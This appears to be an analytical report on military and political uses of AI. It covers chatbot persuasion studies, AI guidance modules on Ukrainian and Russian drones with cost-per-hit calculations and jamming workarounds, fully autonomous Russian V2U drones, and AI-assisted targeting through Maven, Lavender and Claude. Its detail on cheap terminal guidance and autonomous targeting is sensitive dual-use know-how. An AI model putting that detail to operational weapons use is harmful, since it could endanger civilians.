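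Chen and colleagues attribute the models' persuasiveness to recent gains in general capability, but their experiments can't establish this because they did not include a small or much older model. The 2026 experiments show that persuasiveness differed between companies' models and that the models were more persuasive than people. They don't show whether today's frontier models have become more persuasive than the best small ones.

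Access to a frontier model also doesn't guarantee that it will do what the user asks. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models refused almost every request to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. The models in Chen's experiments rarely refused to argue about wages and tuition fees. A government making an ordinary case for foreign aid could probably use any of these models, but a group that wants to incite violence may find a weaker model that it controls more useful.

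### From paid volunteers to wartime audiences

All these experiments recruited volunteers online, in countries at peace. Most participants were discussing domestic policies that they could change their minds about without consequence. People under bombardment, or with relatives at the front, may hold their views about the war much more firmly and may distrust a stranger who argues the enemy's case. A comparison between two models might still hold for these people even if both models persuaded them much less, but nobody has tested this.

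Few people would seek out a nine-minute political argument with a chatbot unless they were paid, so reach matters at least as much as skill. A cheap model that moves each listener by 9 points could match the total effect of one that moves them by 12 if it held a third more conversations. Influence operations such as CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, mostly publish articles rather than hold conversations, so the results for single messages may be a better guide to them.

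Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A brief shift could matter just before a vote on military aid, but in a long war a propagandist would have to keep reaching the same people. Participants in these experiments also heard only one side of an issue. In a war, both sides can use AI on the same audience. A small difference between their models might then matter more, or their efforts might largely cancel out.

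## Field reports on AI-guided drones in Ukraine and Russia

Armies rarely run controlled trials during a war, so what outsiders know about AI-guided drones in Ukraine comes mostly from soldiers, manufacturers, strike videos and captured wreckage. Unlike laboratory tests, this evidence covers real combat, but many of the people who supply it want to sell a product, protect a secret or keep an ally's support.

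### What a guidance module does

Most attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching live video from a camera on the nose. The pilot needs a radio link, and both armies jam radio. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 250 metres in 10 seconds, so the pilot could lose control for that long before impact.

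A guidance module, like the Skynode S described earlier, flies the drone over this last stretch even if jamming cuts the link. One made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law consists of a camera and a small computer board and costs about $50 to $100. The pilot flies by hand until the target is in view, then flips a switch. A red square appears around the target and the module takes over the flying. One program tracks the target in the video, another steers the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

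VGI-9, another widely used system, also has a mode for when jamming starts before the pilot has found a target. The drone holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. After the system locks on to a target, the pilot can still adjust the aim as long as the link lasts.

Finding a target without a pilot is harder than following a target already found, though some products attempt it. The maker of a module called ZIR says the device can detect infantry, trucks and tanks by itself and lock on from a kilometre away.

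Guidance also reduces the skill a pilot needs. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. This may matter as much as accuracy for an army short of trained people.

### Ukraine's small models

Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The interviewees described a common approach of training small models on small datasets instead of building one large model for everything. A team can retrain a small model quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage or decoys.

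Much of the software is free. Ukrainian engineers adapt open-source vision programs. ZIR's makers trained their model on openly available pictures and use ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, for navigation. A highly customised system is often not worth the expense for a drone that explodes when it reaches its target.

Good training footage is harder to get than software. The Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers team began in 2022 by training models on film from roadside cameras, but these models became much less useful once the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along main roads. The team then built a large collection of labelled drone footage, with rules for recording details such as resolution and season. It keeps a separate test set that includes tanks in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Approved companies can ask for footage that matches their own drone's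 camera and altitude, and train on it without taking a copy away.

In Forces News, the drone expert David Hambling puts Ukraine's footage in 2024 at about 2 million hours and says Russia has no comparable storage system. Other weak actors can therefore copy only part of the small-model approach, because an insurgent group can download the same detector in minutes but not that much footage of the vehicles it wants to hit.

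### From hit rate to cost

The best-known figure in the CSIS study is that autonomous navigation raises the share of attacks that succeed from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers.

If every drone has the same chance of hitting, independent of the others, then:

expected drones per hit = 1 ÷ hit rate

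Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent cuts the average number of drones a unit needs per hit from 6.7 to 1.3. If a plain drone costs an illustrative $500, each hit costs $3,333 at the 15 percent rate. Adding a $75 module raises the drone's price to $575, but at the 75 percent rate each hit costs $767, or 77 percent less.

The saving shrinks if the module costs more or works less well in practice. The table compares the cost per hit for the same $500 drone with a cheap module and with an expensive one.

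| Hit rate with module | Drones per hit | Cost per hit, $75 module | Cost per hit, $500 module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 | $2,875 | $5,000 |
| 30% | 3.3 | $1,917 | $3,333 |
| 50% | 2.0 | $1,150 | $2,000 |
| 75% | 1.3 | $767 | $1,333 |

A module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by a larger proportion than it raises the drone's price. The $75 module adds 15 percent to the price, so it only has to raise the hit rate from 15 percent to a little over 17. The $500 module doubles the price, so it has to double the hit rate. The cheap module would pay for itself even if the actual improvement were several times smaller than reported.

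Ukraine's best crews have less to gain from a module than its newest ones. CSIS reports that highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without one. At 40 percent, a hit with a plain drone costs $1,250, so a $75 module that raised the success rate to 75 percent would cut the cost per hit by 39 percent instead of 77.

Averages also don't show the value of hitting a target quickly. Two drones with a 75 percent hit rate have a 94 percent chance of at least one hit. At a 15 percent hit rate, it would take about 17 drones to get the same chance, and a truck would probably drive away before all of them arrived.

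### How far to trust the figure

The 70 to 80 percent figure comes from officers who want more of these drones and companies that sell them. No one tested the same crews with identical drones, with and without modules, against similar targets. Units that received modules early may have had better pilots or may have saved the modules for easier targets. The numbers are also imprecise, since the study describes the gain as three to four times, but an increase from 15 to 75 percent is fivefold.

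A newer claim, reported in Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026), is slightly lower. The Fourth Law says its TFL-1 module makes a drone four times more likely to hit. From a starting hit rate of 15 percent, that would mean 60 percent, or about 1.7 drones per hit. This isn't independent confirmation, because The Fourth Law was also one of the companies Bondar interviewed.

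The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) gave a much less favourable account in June 2025. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and called the technology "raw" and its results on front-line drones mediocre. The drones had trouble homing in on moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. These results are hard to reconcile with the one-kilometre range advertised for ZIR, or with the claim that VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving at 80 kilometres an hour. Makers may be quoting their best conditions, and cameras differ, but a buyer would be wise to assume the lower figures.

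The same manufacturer said that terminal guidance usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to use it. That could explain why the two accounts differ. If 40 percent of drones get close enough to lock on and 75 percent of those hit, the hit rate per launch is 30 percent. A maker's report of 75 percent and a battalion's report of 30 percent could then both be accurate. The $75 module would still be worth buying, because even at 30 percent it cuts the cost per hit by more than 40 percent.

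A hit doesn't always destroy the target. CSIS notes that guidance systems usually get a drone to the vehicle but can't reliably steer it into the most vulnerable part, so some tanks will need a second drone.

### How many drones carry AI

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War found that by June 2025 neither Ukraine nor Russia was using AI drones at scale.

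AI guidance has become much more common since then. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that FPVs began to get it on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that strike well behind the front. Axe contrasts this with the experience of Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian drone team in early 2025, disillusioned by how easily jamming defeated its FPVs.

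Ukraine made an estimated 4 million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025 and is on course for 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Axe puts the output of the longer-range strike drones at tens of thousands a year. Even 60,000 of them would be about 1 percent of 6 million, so the overall share of AI-guided drones depends almost entirely on how many of the millions of FPVs carry a module. "Large scale" could mean 5 percent of FPVs or half.

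The most quoted statistics on drone warfare show the importance of drones but not of AI. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said drones made 95 percent of battlefield strikes. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPVs. Both figures include drones that people flew by hand.

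### Fibre-optic cables

Fibre-optic drones get round jamming without any AI. Each one unwinds a hair-thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries video to the pilot and commands back as pulses of light. The pilot keeps control until impact and can choose exactly where to hit.

Russia introduced fibre-optic drones in 2024 and eventually used them to retake most of the territory that Ukraine had captured in Russia's Kursk region, according to Euromaidan Press. The Institute for the Study of War notes that armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades. Russian developers probably chose fibre partly to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature, and Ukraine then had to catch up quickly.

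The cable adds weight, which leaves less for explosives and shortens the flight, and each drone needs a pilot's full attention. Even so, its use has grown quickly. Fibre-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026). The National Guard may not be typical, since StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share in April at 32 percent for Ukraine as a whole and 24 percent for Russia.

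This growth is a reason to doubt that guidance modules reach 75 percent in ordinary use. If they did, units would have much less reason to put up with a heavy spool of cable, though some may prefer the precise aim that cable allows or be unable to get enough modules. At short range, AI competes with cable, a simpler technology that works very well and lets a force without AI defeat jamming. AI has a stronger advantage at distances that no practical cable can reach.

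### Russia under sanctions

Russia is a useful test of whether a country cut off from frontier AI can still field good military AI. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) draws on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. She finds that Russia adapts open-weight language models, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military software instead of trying to compete in frontier AI. It puts narrow vision models on its drones.

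The Molniya is the best example of a modest system in mass use. Volunteers first built this fixed-wing attack drone in garages from foam, plywood and civilian electronics, and the state then paid for large-scale production. It originally cost about $300. All versions now in mass production have basic AI functions. The operator locks on to a target, and if the link fails, the software keeps steering towards a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or a van.

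In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and about 400 Lancets, the more sophisticated drone central to Ruzic's argument that constraint helps. Bondar puts the price of a Lancet at around $50,000, well above Ruzic's figure, and concludes that expensive designs struggle to compete with simple ones that are reliable enough. The launch figures support her point about production, but they don't show how many of either drone hit anything.

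Observers can also easily mistake a Lancet pilot's work for AI. One operator described a feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. But when the manufacturer publicised a video of a Lancet hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied it told Bondar that a person had probably flown the Lancet all the way. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locks on to an armored vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

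The V2U, which carries the foreign processors described earlier, is much more autonomous than the Molniya. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in mid-2025 had modems for the mobile phone network. Those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment, so no operator could have been choosing their targets. The vision model on board is reportedly YOLOv5, a free object detector from 2020. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. She also describes groups of six or seven V2Us that, judging by their behaviour, seem to recognise one another by painted wing markings.

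An old, free model is therefore enough for a drone that searches for and attacks targets by itself, provided its owner accepts that it may kill civilians by mistake. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Russia has continued to develop the drone despite civilian casualties. An army that wanted to avoid such attacks would need a person in control or a much better model.

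More ambitious Russian projects have done badly. The company Kronshtadt promised a large combat drone that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones, but Bondar found no evidence that the swarm ever saw combat. By August 2025 the company was heading for bankruptcy. Its trouble with debts, investors and foreign parts had little to do with the size of its AI models, so the case is better evidence about industry than about the gap between frontier and modest models.

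### Foreign chips

Russia's modest systems still depend on foreign parts. Bondar examined a database of parts that Ukrainian military intelligence had recovered from Russian weapons and picked out 705 sensors, processors and memory units from drones that could support AI. Companies based in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total.

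China still matters, because the figures are based on where each manufacturer has its headquarters, and Western chips now reach Russia mainly through China and Hong Kong. The count also includes any processor that could in theory run AI, so many of the 465 may have done ordinary work. Only a few, such as the Jetson modules in a V2U and a Shahed long-range drone, clearly indicate serious onboard AI.

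Small processors are hard to block because they are also used in cameras, robots and factory machines worldwide. Sanctions may still raise their prices and limit quantities, but a count of recovered parts can't show this.

Bondar credits training at least as much as hardware. Russian volunteer drone schools taught new systems faster than the army did, and in August 2024 the Russian defence ministry set up a unit called Rubicon to spread their methods. Ukrainian soldiers noticed that where Rubicon operated, Russian crews abruptly began targeting the antennas and supply lines that Ukrainian drone teams rely on. This fits Horowitz's theory that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. An armed group with no safe rear area would find this kind of training hard to copy.

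### The campaign against Russian supply lines

In 2026, AI-guided drones began to affect more than single engagements, as Ukraine used them to attack trucks, fuel tankers and trains far behind the front. An anonymous officer of the First Azov Corps gives two reasons for these attacks in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. A car near the front might carry 40 litres of fuel, while a tanker further back carries several tonnes, and the rear is too large for Russia to protect all of it.

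The corps took cheap fixed-wing drones with a range of about 50 kilometres and modified them to reach up to 250. It began using them in combat in January or February 2026. The AI helps with navigation, identifies vehicles and guides the final approach, which lets a crew launch several drones at once. The AI could carry out the whole attack, but the officer says the unit's policy is that a person decides whether to strike.

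One of these drones is the Hornet, made by the American firm Swift Beat, part of Eric Schmidt's group of defence ventures. It costs less than $10,000 to produce, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Commanders told the journalist Okunev, who spent several days with a Hornet crew, that the drone had made successful strikes ten times as frequent in some areas. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, reports that analysts could assess 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May 2026, part of a rise that began in January.

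The officer says the strikes have caused fuel shortages, and Russia's reaction suggests that the strikes are doing damage. Russia has hung nets deep in its own territory and posted men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. Some trucks now have zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the drones' recognition software. If stripes or other camouflage work, Ukraine will need to retrain its models, which should be manageable as long as its crews keep collecting footage of the camouflaged trucks.

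It is much harder to say how much of this success is due to AI. The drones also gained range, and some now carry Starlink satellite terminals, which keep the operator in contact far beyond ordinary radio range. The officer estimates that jamming accounts for only about 10 percent of Russia's effort against drones, so resistance to jamming can't be the whole explanation. Euromaidan Press' *Donetsk was Russia's safe rear. Now AI drones hunt its supply trucks* adds that Russian air defences had deteriorated badly, which made it easier for every kind of drone to operate. A tenfold increase in strikes could come from any mixture of these changes.

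The Hornet can't be downloaded by just anyone, either. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) notes that its maker doesn't publish even general specifications. Russia has captured a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. The drone doesn't need a frontier model on board, but Ukraine got it through an American partner with money and engineers. An insurgent group without such a partner would have to settle for something closer to the Molniya.

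Russia has used drones against roads too. ISW reports that short-range Russian drones made a highway behind the Ukrainian front so dangerous that the government temporarily banned civilians from parts of it. Both sides can therefore wage drone campaigns against supply lines, and Ukraine's advantage in 2026 has come from greater reach and from acting before Russia had a good defence.

### Who is winning

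In March 2026, US intelligence judged that Russia had the upper hand. In May, Russia suffered its first monthly net loss of territory in years, according to RSIS. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reports that by 1 November, ISW had concluded that Russia had lost ground for a second month running and no longer held the initiative in much of the theatre.

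November was less clear because two counts disagree. According to *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026), ISW credited Russia with a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres, about 0.003 percent of Ukraine. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) counted six consecutive weeks of net Russian losses up to the end of the month, though the last week's loss was the smallest and Ukraine gained nothing that week. The two counts may differ in how they treat ground that Russian soldiers had already infiltrated. By either count, Russia's advance has more or less stopped, but Ukraine hasn't begun to drive Russian forces out.

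Horowitz and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to drones, and some of it to greater autonomy. Small vision models can't be the only cause, because Russia also puts them on mass-produced drones. Ukraine also had more footage, millions of drones without AI, and Western money, including a planned European loan of €90 billion, of which €6 billion is for drones.

Ukraine's experience counts against the strongest version of the claim that AI needs frontier models to change wars, because narrow systems have at least helped it to stop a much larger army. But Ukraine has rich allies and still relies on the United States for Patriot missiles, so its experience is a poor guide to what an isolated side could achieve. Horowitz and colleagues also doubt that its progress with drones has made a settlement more likely while Putin refuses to negotiate.

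## Operational records of AI-assisted targeting

Ukraine and Russia put small models on cheap drones. The United States also runs a frontier model at headquarters, and its 2026 war with Iran is the largest test so far of what that model adds. Most of the evidence consists of counts of targets struck, staff needed and hours saved. Armed forces can count these well, but they choose which numbers to release and rarely say how often the software was wrong.

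### From sensor data to a proposed target

Much of Maven Smart System is ordinary software for combining data. CSIS reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected it to 179 data sources by 2024. The table shows, step by step, how the system handles a missile launcher parked in a valley.

| Step | What happens | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collection | Video, radar and intercepted signals arrive on one map | Data-integration software |
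| 2. Detection | A yellow box appears around a possible launcher | Vision model |
| 3. Checking | An analyst accepts or rejects the label | Person |
| 4. Context | The analyst asks what else is known about the site, or looks for patterns in earlier detections | Language model |
| 5. Matching | The system ranks aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike | Recommendation algorithm |
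| 6. Decision | A commander approves the strike and a user sends the order | Person |
| 7. Assessment | Drones or satellites film the result | Sensors and a person |

The vision models in step 2 go through more images than human analysts could feasibly review. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

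The language model's role is harder to determine. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, has said that language models can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. Palantir's demonstrations show similar uses, but one from 2023 depicted features the company was still planning. Maven ran for years before it included Claude, so the process works without a frontier model, though analysts have to read more reports themselves.

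Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that people originally acted at six points in the decision cycle. In the version she studied in 2023 and 2024, computers had taken over three of those points and a person only supervised at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

### One official's three numbers

An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and drone pictures, gave the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, reports the official's claim that vision models raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000.

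Both sides can cite these figures. The narrow models multiplied capacity by at least ten, compared with five for the frontier model, but the frontier model added 4,000 targets a day, compared with about 900 for the narrow models.

The numbers are weak evidence, though. They come from one person, whose agency was responsible for producing Maven's vision models, and they describe what US forces could do rather than what they did. Other writers have since restated the claim in ways that change its meaning. Steckler writes about targets processed per day, and CSIS writes about targeting speed.

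Much else changed while the models were improving. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, has said that people in his line of work once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes at that ratio, cutting the collection time from 97 minutes to 7 would reduce the total to 10 minutes and raise output tenfold without any AI model. Cukor's percentages are surely rough, but based on them, a shared map could account for much of the first jump.

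Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the best vision models mean nothing to analysts who work from PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens. He said the breakthrough came when Maven's engineers sat with users and rebuilt the tools around how those users make decisions. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Both accounts fit Horowitz and Ding's emphasis on adoption over invention.

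An army exercise provides better evidence than the official's numbers. In 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps needed about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Palantir announced the deal to bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024, so a frontier model probably contributed little to this result. The comparison also shows that an army without AI could work as fast if it had enough staff. But an exercise has no real enemy, and the assessment did not establish how much of the reduction in staff came from AI and how much from the shared map.

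None of these figures measures how many of the proposed targets were correct. If 2 percent are wrong, a system that handles 1,000 targets a day produces 20 mistakes a day, and one that handles 5,000 produces 100. A longer target list also leaves less time to check each target. Twenty people working 12 hours each have 240 hours in total, which allows more than two hours per target for 100 targets, 14 minutes for 1,000 and less than 3 minutes for 5,000. A real headquarters at war has more than 20 people, but the time per target still falls unless its staff grows as fast as its target list.

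### The war with Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The average after the first day was about 325, which is a third of the capacity the NGA official credited to vision models alone and less than 7 percent of the capacity with language models.

If the official was right, American forces had far more targeting capacity than they used. At 5,000 a day, they would have struck 190,000 targets in 38 days and needed at least that many bombs and missiles. Aircraft, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets probably limited the campaign long before the speed of the software did. Even the first day's total is not clear evidence of AI's effect, because air forces normally prepare their opening targets well in advance. Manson said in her interview with Hendrix that the total didn't have to be due to AI.

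The language model may have helped in ways that a count of targets would not show, such as freeing staff for other work or shortening the search for a launcher that was about to move. Central Command says AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Stanley gave Congress a similar figure, "from days into seconds", but also said that the time to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. His two figures presumably refer to different steps, and Stanley, who runs the programme, was asking Congress to support its expansion. Cutting a step to seconds matters when the target is a mobile launcher, but not when a commander is working through a list of fixed buildings.

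The bombing did not win the war, which had brought no decisive result by November. Steckler concluded in August that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but had "neither led to strategic success" nor changed the nature of how America fights. He compares the count of targets to the hundreds of thousands of attack sorties over Vietnam, which measured effort but gave little indication of progress. Manson quotes Jim Mattis, a former defence secretary, as saying that targetry is no substitute for strategy.

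The Iran campaign is a fairly good test of a frontier model for targeting, and it counts against the idea that faster targeting wins wars. It hardly tests the use of such a model for strategy, because US forces mostly used Claude to speed up work they already knew how to do. Believers in frontier AI expect its largest benefits in planning and foresight, and Cukor told Manson that AI should help a military ask better questions and prepare properly. There is no public sign that anyone asked a model whether the bombing would achieve its aims, or would have listened to the answer. If Fearon is right that long-range forecasts fail mainly for lack of information, a better model might not have predicted the outcome either.

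The war shows that a much weaker state can survive an opponent with frontier AI, at least for a time. Iran kept firing missiles and drones, some of them at commercial data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Stanley complained that shooting down a $20,000 drone with a missile that costs millions is "a losing equation". Iran held out in large part because of its size and its stock of missiles, which most insurgents lack.

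### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed well over 100 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that US military investigators had preliminarily found American forces responsible. Officers had apparently relied on outdated information about the building, which had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base.

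Nobody has shown publicly that AI selected the school. If the inquiry was right, a more accurate vision model would have made no difference, because the building was at the location listed in the database. A general model might have raised a doubt by comparing the entry with recent satellite pictures and local web pages, as might an analyst with half an hour to spare. The case is a reason to worry about old data and hurried checks, whichever kind of model a headquarters uses.

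The Pentagon has reduced its ability to find such mistakes. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the office that tests weapons and closed a centre for protecting civilians, according to Tom's Hardware. The outlet also quotes the head of the NGA, who planned for Maven to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. Experts have urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share as much with the public as it used to (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

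### Maven in Somalia and Syria

Somalia provides an older record, dating from when Maven had only early vision models. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined it for Airwars, a British group that collects local reports of civilian deaths from air strikes and grades their reliability. The study compares the two years before Maven reached a base in Somalia, in December 2017, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

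| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths tripled mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small, chance could easily explain the difference.

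A bigger problem is that President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017. Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The strict rules covered about two-thirds of the "before" period and none of the "after" period. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. The study contains no claim that AI caused the increase.

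The totals also depend on what Airwars counts. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for all years since 2007, but the study's two periods alone add up to 104. The study must have used a broader rule or later revisions. Official figures can't resolve the difference, because the US military recognised hardly any of these deaths. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020, US Africa Command had admitted to killing two civilians in more than a decade of operations in Somalia.

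Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, is sound. It weakens a common argument for military AI, which advocates have long promised would be more precise.

The Somali deployment also shows how poor a narrow system can be. Manson told Hendrix that the first models judged each video frame separately, which made the boxes flicker, and marked so many objects that the analysts soon stopped using them. Maven sent someone to work alongside the analysts and gradually tune the software with them. Opinion began to change when a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. But Manson says the technology was "extremely shonky for years after that". According to her book, the first models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30 percent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10.

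Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful strike. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he told the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it or had no time to find out.

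### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza is the clearest case of narrow systems used on a very large scale. A system called the Gospel proposed buildings to attack, and another called Lavender rated how likely individual people were to belong to Hamas or another armed group. Neither needed a frontier language model. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that its AI system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war, before ChatGPT existed. That daily rate is more than 700 times higher, a far larger increase than the NGA official claimed for Maven. But Kochavi was praising a force he had commanded, and he compared a day of war with a year that was presumably mostly calm.

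Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. As Abraham describes it, the system learned the characteristics of known militants, such as sharing a chat group with another suspect or changing phones often, then scored people across Gaza from 1 to 100. In the first weeks of the war, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, ten people could review all 37,000 names in about 21 hours each.

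The officers said that a manual check of several hundred names had found Lavender to be right about 90 percent of the time. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the check relied on the intelligence service's own view of who was a militant and, according to the officers, the cut-off score changed with the demand for targets. They said typical mistakes included marking police officers and rescue workers whose communications resembled those of militants, or people who had been given a militant's old phone.

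The Israeli military disputes much of this. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It has released no data that would let outsiders check either account.

If Abraham's sources are right, the number of civilian deaths depended more on policy than on accuracy. They said commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks of the war and preferred to bomb suspects at home. Under those rules, commanders would still have bombed family houses even if they had used a frontier model with a 1 percent error rate.

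The software used in Gaza supports the case for modest systems, but Lavender also depended on surveillance of the phones and contacts of most of the population. Israel had built up that surveillance over many years, and few insurgents or besieged governments could match it. Israel also didn't rely only on narrow systems. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply after October 2023, partly to transcribe and translate intercepted messages. As in Iran, having many targets did not settle the war, and Hamas still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

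### Could the Pentagon replace Claude?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best available test of how much a rich military depends on one frontier model. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings, and that US forces were still using it in Iran after the order to remove it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared that a supplier could shut off its model in the middle of an operation. He said that he and his colleagues grasped this risk when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, had used Claude. Defense One quotes him as calling this "a whoa moment".

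Estimates of how long the Pentagon would take to replace Claude varied widely. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that swapping models takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported Stanley's estimate that it would take more than a month just to start the transition. Some users warned that the replacement could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

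Much of the difficulty in removing Claude came from what people had built around it. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two people who said that Maven used many prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers at the Pentagon were frustrated to lose Claude Code, and some staff delayed the removal. So the military depended on a frontier model for software development as well as for work at headquarters.

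The switch went faster than the pessimists expected. In September, about six months after the order, Michael said that 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had switched "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports his claim that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Michael had led the break with Anthropic, so he had reason to call it a success. The Pentagon has not published a comparison of targeting speed or errors before and after the switch, and the heaviest bombing of Iran had probably ended by the time Maven switched.

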